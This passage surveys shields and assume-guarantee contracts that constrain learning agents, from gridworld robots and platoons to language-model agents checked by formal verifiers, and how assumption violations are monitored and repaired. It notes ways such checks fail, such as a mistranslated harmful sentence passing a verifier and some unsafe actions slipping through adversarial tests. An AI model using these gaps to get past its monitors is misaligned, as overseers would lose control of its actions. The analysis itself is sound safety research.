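4. It rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, removes every action at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

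The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the pressure builds up. Take a trained agent 1 that steps aside with probability 0.1 percent, and set γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. The template contains one live group, with "step aside" as its only action. The shield then changes the agent's behaviour like this:

| Steps in the doorway since it last stepped aside | Chance of stepping aside next |
|---|---|
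| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 190 | 100% |

The first entry is zero because 0.1 percent is below the threshold. After that the chance rises quickly, and the agent has only about a 3 percent chance of staying for ten steps or more, compared with 99 percent without the shield.

In the last row, the probability of staying has fallen to the threshold, so the shield removes that action. In general, an agent has to take an action from a live group after at most max(1, (1/θ − 1)/γ) visits without one, which is 190 here. So the promise holds on every run, not just with probability one. In effect, the shield has replaced the liveness promise with a deadline, much as the ten-step rule does. But a mask with a ten-step limit does nothing until the limit and then forces the move, whereas this shield usually gets the agent to leave well before its deadline. An operator can also change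 γ while the robot is running, for instance to send it to a charger urgently when its battery is low.

Enforcement lowers the agent's reward. Anand and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, some choice of γ and θ keeps the long-run average reward within ε of the original policy's. This holds if the promise is to visit certain states infinitely often, and if the agent can keep this promise from every state and can get from any state to any other. The result is less useful to agent 2 than it sounds, because agent 1 gives up little reward only if it leaves rarely. With γ = 0.001, the deadline grows to 19,000 steps, and the threshold stops agent 1 from leaving at all during its first 52 steps.

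The experiments show the same trade-off. In 383 random grids of between 5×5 and 13×13 cells, a robot first learned to maximize its average reward. The shield then had to make it keep visiting a target region in tests of 100,000 steps each. For comparison, a simpler method added randomness to the learned policy. At similar reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often than the randomized robot, which reached it only by chance and never exceeded a very low visit rate. Raising γ increased the visits and lowered the reward, and the effect was stronger in the 189 grids where the target was far from the rewards than in the 194 where it was close. The tests include no other shield because the tools for the closest methods weren't accessible.

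A second test used a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield made it land on the pad. The evidence for this is recordings, not a measured success rate.

The method shields a policy only after training, so it doesn't protect an agent that is still exploring. Anand and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary safety shield during training to keep the agent in the region where it can still meet its goals. The method also handles only one agent at a time. In principle it fits the negotiated factory contract well, because each robot's side of that contract is a template that the shield could make a learned policy follow, but this use hasn't been tested in the published work.

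### Rewarding agents for keeping a contract

Another approach is to train the agent to satisfy the contract. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) wrote each contract as a regular language, a set of sequences that a finite automaton can recognize. The agent earns a reward when the automaton accepts the run, so maximizing the expected reward means maximizing the probability that the agent keeps its side of the contract.

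Each agent trains in a game against an opponent that plays the role of its neighbours. In every step, the opponent announces a label, a coarse fact about a neighbour such as "between 10 and 20 cars are waiting". The agent then picks an action, and the opponent picks the worst neighbour state that fits the label. The opponent may not choose labels that break the neighbour's own contract. When the agents later run together, each has to get its neighbours' labels through observation or communication.

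Let v₁ and v₂ be the probabilities with which two agents can keep their promises within n steps in these games. Then the system as a whole satisfies

- P(both promises hold within n steps) ≥ v₁ · v₂

The probabilities multiply because the two components move independently given the current states, and a real neighbour can't do worse than the worst case. The bound weakens as the team grows. For nine components, it is 91 percent if each achieves 99 percent, and 39 percent if each achieves 90 percent.

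The deadline of n steps affects the bound. Suppose the first of the two components that copy each other's previous value also tosses a coin at the start and sets its variable to 1 on heads. Any variable that reaches 1 stays there, and both components promise "eventually 1". With a deadline, the worst case includes a partner that reaches 1 too late to be copied before the deadline, so the bound is 0, which is correct but useless. Kazemi and colleagues also state a version without a deadline, in which the worst case covers only partners that eventually succeed. Each component is certain to succeed with such a partner, so this bound is 1. But on tails both variables stay at 0 forever, so the true probability is one half, and this version of the bound seems to be wrong.

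All three experiments ran on a laptop, and all exploited symmetry by training one policy for several identical components:

- Two agents swapped places on a 4×3 grid without colliding, after 10 minutes of learning.
- Sixteen rooms in a ring each had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach 21 to 22 degrees at least once. Learning also took 10 minutes.
- Nine traffic lights each had to keep their queue at 20 cars or fewer for 100 steps. Learning took 100 minutes.

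For the rooms and the traffic lights, Kazemi and colleagues estimated the success probability at each stage of training from 1,000 simulated runs. These estimates measure how well the policies perform, but the bound requires exact worst-case values, which a neural network only approximates. Nothing protects the agents while they learn, and on the grid the initial random policy fails the task.

### Contracts for teams of different agents

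*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) also uses statistical promises, but the program assigns each promise to an agent. In the main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze as they do in chess, pressing coloured plates to open gates until the king can reach a throne.

An automaton describes the team's task as a sequence of events, with alternative routes. The yellow plate comes up twice on one route, and different pieces may have to press it each time, so the method first gives each occurrence of an event its own name. It then builds a small automaton for each occurrence with just three states:

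- armed: the team may still need this event later
- active: the team can carry it out now
- resolved: the team can no longer need it

Klukas and Neary prove that these small automata, running together, reproduce the original task exactly. Earlier methods had to search for a way to divide the task and then check that it worked.

A contract covers one or more of these events. For each event, it gives a time limit and a required probability of success, and specifies how the team chooses the next event. The probability must hold from the worst state in which the event can begin. Because the requirements apply event by event, an engineer can replace one agent with another that meets the same contract without rechecking the rest of the team.

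Training alternates between two steps. An optimization program assigns events to agents and sets the required probabilities, keeping them as close as possible to the agents' current success rates. The agents that fall short then train further, and the program runs again with their new success rates. In the maze, the king at first succeeded at the opening yellow plate in only 1 percent of attempts and at the throne in 55 percent, so the program switched the team to the other route. After 2.75 million training steps, the six events on the chosen route had estimated success rates of 98 to 100 percent. Multiplying these rates gives about 96 percent for the whole route. The team completed the maze in the one full run that Klukas and Neary report.

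On three other benchmarks, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final test, while three competing methods were less consistent. The competing methods' training loops also took about 7 to 11 times as long in short timing tests. Klukas and Neary caution against reading much into this difference because their own agents used simple lookup tables while the competitors trained neural networks, and because the tests didn't measure the time needed to reach a given success rate.

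The guarantee is weaker than the word "contract" suggests. Each success rate is estimated from 128 test episodes, and Klukas and Neary say that these estimates are not certified lower bounds. Even if all 128 episodes succeed, the result only shows with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at least about 97.7 percent. That bound applies to an average starting state, whereas the contract concerns the worst one. The agents are also unrestricted during training, so the pieces learn by trial and error to avoid the maze's lava, which disables any piece that enters it.

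The method also avoids the doorway problem by assumption. Only one event can be in progress at a time, and every agent not involved in it must follow an idle policy that doesn't obstruct the others. Idle pieces in the maze can safely stand still because pieces can share a cell, but an agent that idles in the corridor's doorway blocks agent 2.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that a shield that enforces a probability limit, instead of leaving it to training, cannot be both safe and maximally permissive. A maximally permissive shield never blocks an agent that already keeps within the limit. For example, a robot must keep its probability of crashing to at most 1 percent. A coin toss sends it left or right, and each side has a shortcut with a 2 percent risk. An agent that takes only the left shortcut has a total risk of 1 percent, and so does one that takes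 only the right. A shield that never interferes with either agent must allow both shortcuts. As at the junction, allowing both choices is unsafe even though each is acceptable alone, because an agent that takes the shortcut on whichever side it lands has a total risk of 2 percent.

### Language-model agents

*VACS* applies assume-guarantee shields to language models that solve a problem together. The system turns each step of a model's written reasoning into a structured action with an operation, its arguments and a claim. A verifier checks this action against formal rules, such as "no step contradicts an established fact". If the action fails, the shield generates alternatives, discards those that also fail and picks the remaining one closest to the original. If none remains, the agent abstains. The agent therefore always has an allowed action, but if it keeps abstaining, it never gives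 an answer.

Each agent assumes that the messages it receives satisfy certain interface predicates. These are conditions stated in a vocabulary of symbols that all the agents share and that the verifier can check. In return, every step the agent carries out must satisfy its own rules and preserve a local invariant. The method then requires that

- each agent's assumption implies its guarantee,
- all the guarantees together imply all the assumptions, and
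- all the guarantees together imply the global requirement.

The first two conditions form the circular rule to which the two copiers are a counterexample. Lock-step rounds can fix the rule if agents read only messages from earlier rounds, because each guarantee can then hold for one round longer than its assumption. *VACS* appeals to induction over synchronized rounds, but its conditions don't state this restriction on messages. Its guarantee doesn't cover agents that answer whenever they are ready, as many language-model agents do.

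The choice of rules is a bigger problem. Each agent has weights for five values, including safety, and the weights sum to 1. Its shield enforces the rule for a value only if that value's weight is above a threshold, so an agent with a low weight for safety gets a shield without the safety rule. At the threshold of 0.4 that the paper calls optimal, no shield can enforce more than two of the five rules, because three weights above 0.4 would sum to more than 1.

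The tests used four agents, instructed to emphasize different values, on questions from mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Logical inconsistencies fell from 31.7 percent with majority voting to 7.8 percent with shields alone and 0.0 percent with the full system. When the researchers removed only the shields, the rate on the mathematics questions rose from 0.0 to 14.7 percent. This is fair evidence that the shields help. In adversarial tests, however, the system rejected or replaced 96.8 percent of unsafe actions, so about 3 percent got through. The paper doesn't report checking the three conditions for the agents it tested. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. For example, it gives accuracy on the same benchmark as 82.0 percent at the optimal threshold but 95.0 percent in the main results. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the claimed guarantee, and the paper describes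 the work as a proof of concept. The shields act only when the models answer questions, not during training.

Two other papers offer weaker guarantees. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks the sequence of tools that an agent calls. Under a rule like "every request eventually gets a response", it counts an unanswered request as pending, not as a violation, so it reports on liveness without enforcing it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses statistical guarantees and measures how much the agents' failures depend on each other. If ten agents each meet their guarantee 95 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten meet it together about 60 percent of the time. Without independence, that figure can be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent.

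### Transitions missing from the model

A mask can enforce a safety guarantee from the first training step only if its model contains every transition the real system can make. Adalat and colleagues assume a finite model that is exact for their purposes. A liveness guarantee also requires the agent's own moves to work in the real system. If the door jams and agent 1 can't step aside, raising the probability that it chooses to do so achieves nothing.

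*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a shield can work when part of the model is unknown. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point, and its shield allows it to accelerate only if it could still brake in time. A train at 20 metres per second needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, but 250 metres if the brakes achieve only 0.8. The shield starts with cautious bounds on the braking power and relaxes them as it measures how the train responds. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. It also assumes that the train's response to its controls follows a fixed linear rule, so it does not cover brakes that get worse during the journey. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proves its shield sound against every adversary that an uncertain model allows,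 which helps as long as the model's possibilities include the real environment.

For language models, the translation from text to symbols is part of the model. If the translation maps a harmful sentence to a harmless-looking symbol, a verifier can approve it, and no proof about the symbols would reveal the mistake.

Contracts can also cause missing transitions, because a shield that relies on a partner's promise deletes the moves that would break that promise. This is correct if a mask prevents the partner from making those moves, but if the promise is statistical, the partner can still make them. Suppose agent 1 stays clear of the doorway 99.9 percent of the times that agent 2 enters, and agent 2's shield treats this as "always". Over 1,000 independent crossings, there is a 63 percent chance that the shield lets agent 2 enter at least once while agent 1 is in the way.

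## What happens when an assumption fails at run time?

At the doorway, agent 2 will eventually face a situation outside its shield's model, because agent 1 sometimes breaks its promise. Assumptions can also fail because a partner component has a bug, a road is icier than the model allows, or radiation flips a bit in a correct program's memory. What happens next depends on how engineers set up the shield.

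### When the specification stops constraining anything

A broken safety assumption stays false for the rest of the run, so any later behaviour satisfies "assumption implies guarantee". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives the example of a flight control system that must handle up to 100 planes at once. When the 101st arrives, the system may serve none of them and still satisfy its specification. Making one plane wait would be far better, but the specification doesn't distinguish between the two responses. Strict realizability doesn't help, because it requires the guarantees to hold only until the assumption is first violated.

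For a shield, the effect depends on how engineers define the mask outside the winning region W. Georgescu and colleagues use the rule (W ∧ ρᵉ) → ρˢ, which allows every action outside W because its left side is false there. If the mask contains only the actions whose successors all lie in W, it may be empty. Adalat and colleagues define their masks only inside W. So after the same violation, one shield might allow every action, another might block every action, and a third might have no mask defined.

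But the system may still be in W after a violation. For example, a gust from a direction the model excludes may push a drone into a cell that is in W. If the wind then behaves as expected, the safety proof applies again from that cell, because an ordinary safety shield depends only on the current state.

### How one broken promise spreads

If agent k in an ordered chain violates its guarantee, the guarantees of agents 1 to k−1 still hold, but the soundness proof no longer covers agents k+1 to n. No other agent relies on the last agent's guarantee, so where the order is flexible, it makes sense to put the least reliable agents at the end.

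In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, two cars that collide become "damaged" and stop. Suppose car 3 hits car 4. Car 4 can no longer control its distance to car 5. If car 5 drives on, the gap grows past 200 metres. If car 5 rolls backwards, which the model permits, it hits car 4 and is damaged too. Cars 1 and 2 come earlier in the order, so they should be safe, but only if car 2's local model includes a car in front that stops abruptly after a crash. The full rule includes this case because it removes only behaviour that breaks car 1's guarantee. A handwritten model in which the car in front can brake at no more than 2 m/s² would exclude it.

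In the chemical plant, the damage spreads more slowly because the tanks hold stock. If one of unit 9's three inflows fails, the other two bring in at least 4.3 litres a second, while consumers can take up to 6.3. Unit 9 then loses up to 2 litres a second, so even an almost full tank of 50 litres could be empty after 25 seconds.

When shields rely on each other's guarantees, one violation removes the basis for all of them. On the ring road, the proof for step t+1 requires every car to have met its guarantee through step t. After a single crash, the proof no longer covers any of the cars, although those on the far side of the ring may still be at a safe distance.

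In the contracts of Adalat and colleagues, the masks disappear when an assumption fails. Suppose holder 1 leaves its plate for one step while the runner is far from the door. The global requirement still holds, but holder 1's monitor is now permanently in its bad state, so the product state is outside W. Holder 1, holder 2 and the runner all lose their masks, and they don't get them back when holder 1 returns to its plate.

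### Preparing for violations in advance

Engineers can synthesize a system that tolerates some violations of its assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* surveys several ways to do this, which differ in what they require of the system after a violation.

The most demanding option is to keep every guarantee despite the failure. Ehlers and Topcu (2014) synthesize controllers that do so if at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods, and if these periods are long enough for the system to recover. A reserve of 20 litres could give Unit 9 similar resilience, since it would cover a ten-second failure of one inflow. Once all three inflows work again, the unit's surplus may be as small as 0.15 litres a second, so rebuilding the reserve can take more than two minutes. A second failure before then could empty the tank.

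The reserve also restricts the agent when nothing is wrong. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) describes a similar trade-off between resilience and how well a controller performs against its specification. If a controller can't tolerate violations of every assumption, Ehlers and Topcu's method lists the Pareto-optimal choices for the engineer to pick from.

A weaker requirement is that the system eventually recovers. If the environment breaks its safety assumptions only finitely often, the system may break its safety guarantees only finitely often. Any violation could be the last, so the system has to try to recover after each one. This requirement is reasonable for a system that answers requests, but for a platoon it would permit any finite number of crashes.

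The third option is to limit the damage in proportion to the violation. Robust synthesis assigns weights to the errors of the system and the environment, and keeps the total weight of the system's errors below k times that of the environment's. Suppose a system has to grant two kinds of request immediately but can't grant both at once, and relies on them never arriving together. If they do, skipping one grant is one error for one violation. If the system stopped granting requests altogether, a single violation could lead to an unlimited number of errors, which no fixed k permits. Someone has to choose the weights, though, which is hard if the errors affect different agents. Existing methods also optimize only for the worst case, so the system may do less than it could when the environment behaves better than that.

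When the system can no longer enforce its guarantees, it can follow a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated. A shield could do something similar outside W by allowing only actions that might lead back into it, if there are any.

### What a monitor can detect

A program can check every step against the transition rule ρᵉ and report a violation as soon as it occurs. In Minepump, the rule is violated when methane and high water occur together. The monitors of Adalat and colleagues could check the obligations in a contract the same way.

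No monitor can detect a broken liveness assumption in finite time. If the assumption is that agent 1 eventually leaves the doorway, it may still leave after an hour. Minepump assumes that methane repeatedly clears for two steps in a row. Georgescu and colleagues suggest a warning if this hasn't happened for many steps, but the warning doesn't immediately trigger a repair. If agents promise deadlines instead, monitors can check them.

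Even when a violated assumption is detected immediately, it can be too late to prevent harm. For a car in the middle of the platoon, the first sign that the car behind has violated its guarantee is the crash itself. In Minepump, the violation does no harm and becomes visible before the pump's next setting is chosen, so there is still a chance to choose the right one.

### Repairing the specification

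Georgescu and colleagues use such a monitor to change the shield while the agent is running. When the monitor finds a violation, the method pauses the agent and does the following:

1. **Weaken the assumptions.** A program called ILASP treats the observed run as an example that the assumptions must allow, and looks for weaker assumptions that do. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit given examples.
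2. **Test realizability.** The synthesis tool Spectra checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If so, the method skips the next step.
3. **Weaken the guarantees.** Spectra produces a counterstrategy, and ILASP looks for weaker guarantees that this counterstrategy doesn't violate. These two steps repeat until the specification is realizable.
4. **Rebuild the shield.** Spectra computes the new winning region, and the agent continues under the new mask.

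When the environment violates an assumption at run time, the guarantees may have to be weakened. Refinement before deployment instead adds assumptions until the system can meet its guarantees.

In Minepump, the first step removes the assumption that methane and high water never occur together. The two guarantees then conflict whenever methane and high water do occur together. The repair keeps the methane guarantee and weakens the other to "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump is on in the next step".

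Logic alone can't determine this choice, which depends on knowing that methane explodes. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, point out that weakening the methane rule would also make the specification realizable, and that neither set of guarantees is stronger than the other. They recommend that an algorithm keep both candidates and leave the decision to someone who knows the application.

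They also show that repair can discard more than necessary. In their example, an arbiter grants two devices access to a shared connection on a chip. It may grant access only while it is active, and it is assumed to be active at all times. When this assumption failed, an earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access while inactive. Assuming only that the arbiter is active infinitely often would have kept all the guarantees. However, a monitor could detect a violation of the old assumption but not of the new one.

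Researchers disagree about how far to weaken an assumption. Those working on refinement usually prefer weak assumptions, whereas Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel prefer the strongest ones that allow the observed run. A very weak assumption may generalize in the wrong direction, and a later violation could then force the system to give up a guarantee that it would have kept had the assumption been weakened less. But weakening the assumption less makes further violations more likely, so it works best if each repair is quick and does little harm.

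Their own search is slow. It went through 4,571 candidate specifications for Minepump, and they conclude that engineers would have to prepare such repairs in advance. The simpler method of Georgescu and colleagues runs online, but their reported results don't include repair times. Those times matter because a simulation can be paused while the program looks for a repair, but water keeps flowing into a real mine.

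The larger search also produced a Minepump repair that keeps both original guarantees. But once methane and high water occur together, any pump setting in the next step breaks one of those guarantees. The repair is therefore realizable only if its assumptions can't all remain true after such a state. If so, the repair doesn't determine what the pump should do in the situation that prompted it.

### Methane and high water at the same time

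In the Minepump experiment, agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held. Georgescu and colleagues then tested them in one where methane and high water could coincide. The learning agents' results are averages over ten random seeds:

| Controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed, original specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
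| fixed, repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| learning agent, no shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| learning agent, static shield for both guarantees | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| learning agent, adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |

The static shield passes the agent's action through when the guarantees conflict, so the agent sometimes pumps despite the methane. This is rare, as the agent spent about 99 percent of its steps inside the winning region, but a run succeeds only if it has no violations.

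Success here means meeting the repaired guarantees, because no controller could have met the original ones in a run where methane and high water coincide. The repaired guarantees are weaker but still forbid pumping after methane appears, so the static shield's failure is real. The adaptive shield's score of 1.00 means that it enforced the repaired guarantees, not the original ones.

The adaptive agent's costs were about 25 percent lower than those of the repaired fixed controller. This result mainly supports combining a shield with a learning agent, which can choose when to pump, and gives little evidence about repairing the shield online. A learning agent with a shield built in advance from the repaired specification would have been a better comparison, but the Minepump experiment doesn't include one.

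### A submarine that runs out of oxygen too fast

The Seaquest experiment does include that comparison. The submarine starts each dive with 64 units of oxygen and moves 4 units of depth per step, down to a maximum of 92. The original model assumes that it uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, it used two per step once the oxygen level had fallen to 48. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five random seeds:

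| Agent | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| naive shield, which ignores depth | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| static shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| shield repaired in advance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75.6 |
| adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.8 |
| CPO, no shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22.5 |

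The adaptive shield was as safe as the one repaired in advance, and nobody had to predict the change. Their rewards differed little compared with the variation between seeds. Agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two learning methods designed to keep violations below a limit, never ran out of oxygen either, but they received much less reward.

The repair gave up the goals of repeatedly rescuing divers at depths 68 and 92, but the success rate doesn't reflect this loss because it measures only compliance with the oxygen rule. Giving up these goals was justified if oxygen can fall by two at every step. A round trip to depth 68 takes 34 steps and could then use 68 units, more than the submarine can carry. A round trip to the next diver up, at depth 44, needs at most 44 units.

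### Is the agent still safe at the moment of repair?

Georgescu and colleagues conclude that the new winning region always contains the current state, so the agent still has an allowed action after a repair. This does not follow from the two properties they cite, which are that the new assumptions allow the observed run and that the new guarantees are no stricter than the old ones. Realizability means only that the system can win from its initial states. In their proof sketch, they argue for a different claim, that the new shield enforces the new specification.

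A small change to Seaquest gives a counterexample. Suppose the faster oxygen loss starts at 40 units instead of 48. Under the original model, the submarine may be at depth 92 with 40 units left, because it needs only 23 steps to surface. At two units per step, however, its oxygen lasts only 20 steps. The repaired specification can still be realizable, since a submarine that starts at the surface can avoid diving so deep. But this submarine is already outside the new winning region, so no mask can prevent it from running out of oxygen.

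The published experiment couldn't reveal the problem because the 48 remaining units of oxygen last 24 steps, enough to surface even from the greatest depth. In general, weaker assumptions give the opponent more moves and shrink the winning region, while weaker guarantees enlarge it, so the current state can end up inside or outside it. The method could check which after rebuilding the shield. If the state is outside, the system needs a fallback, such as choosing actions that might still lead back to safety.

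### When other shields rely on the weakened guarantee

Both experiments have a single agent, and Georgescu and colleagues name multi-agent systems as a longer-term goal. With several agents, a repair that weakens one agent's guarantee can invalidate other shields that were working correctly.

If agent k in an ordered chain weakens its guarantee, the later shields that rely on it would need rechecking and may need recomputing. Some of those agents may then have to weaken their own guarantees, but the repair doesn't always reach the end of the chain. Suppose one of unit 9's suppliers can now guarantee only that its dry spells will last at most ten seconds and be far enough apart. Unit 9 could keep its own guarantee by holding 20 litres in reserve, and the units or consumers that rely on it wouldn't be affected.

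A mutual contract needs a new certificate for the whole team. Weaker obligations are easier to keep, but they may no longer imply the global requirement. A repair during a run would also have to run the new monitors over the history so far, then check the current state instead of the initial one.

Even if the repaired contract passes, the team may not be able to complete its task. Suppose a holder in Pressure Plate now guarantees only that it won't leave its plate for more than three steps at a time. The runner's obligation still covers the global requirement, so the contract remains safe. But the method favors larger masks, so it would let the holder leave and keep the runner out of the doorway.

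The agents must also switch to the new masks at the same moment. Suppose the old contract at the junction requires agent 2 to pick 0, and the new one requires agent 1 to do so. If agent 2 switches one step early, both agents are free to pick 1 and can collide. The safety proof by Adalat and colleagues covers only switches between episodes. To switch during a run, the agents would need to communicate, or to have prepared the new contract in advance and agreed on a signal they can all see.

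The repair method treats every violation as new information about the environment. It weakens the assumptions after a single violation and has no step for restoring them. This is reasonable if the oxygen supply has changed permanently. If another agent violated its guarantee because its shield was briefly switched off, switching that shield back on would be better than weakening everyone else's guarantees.
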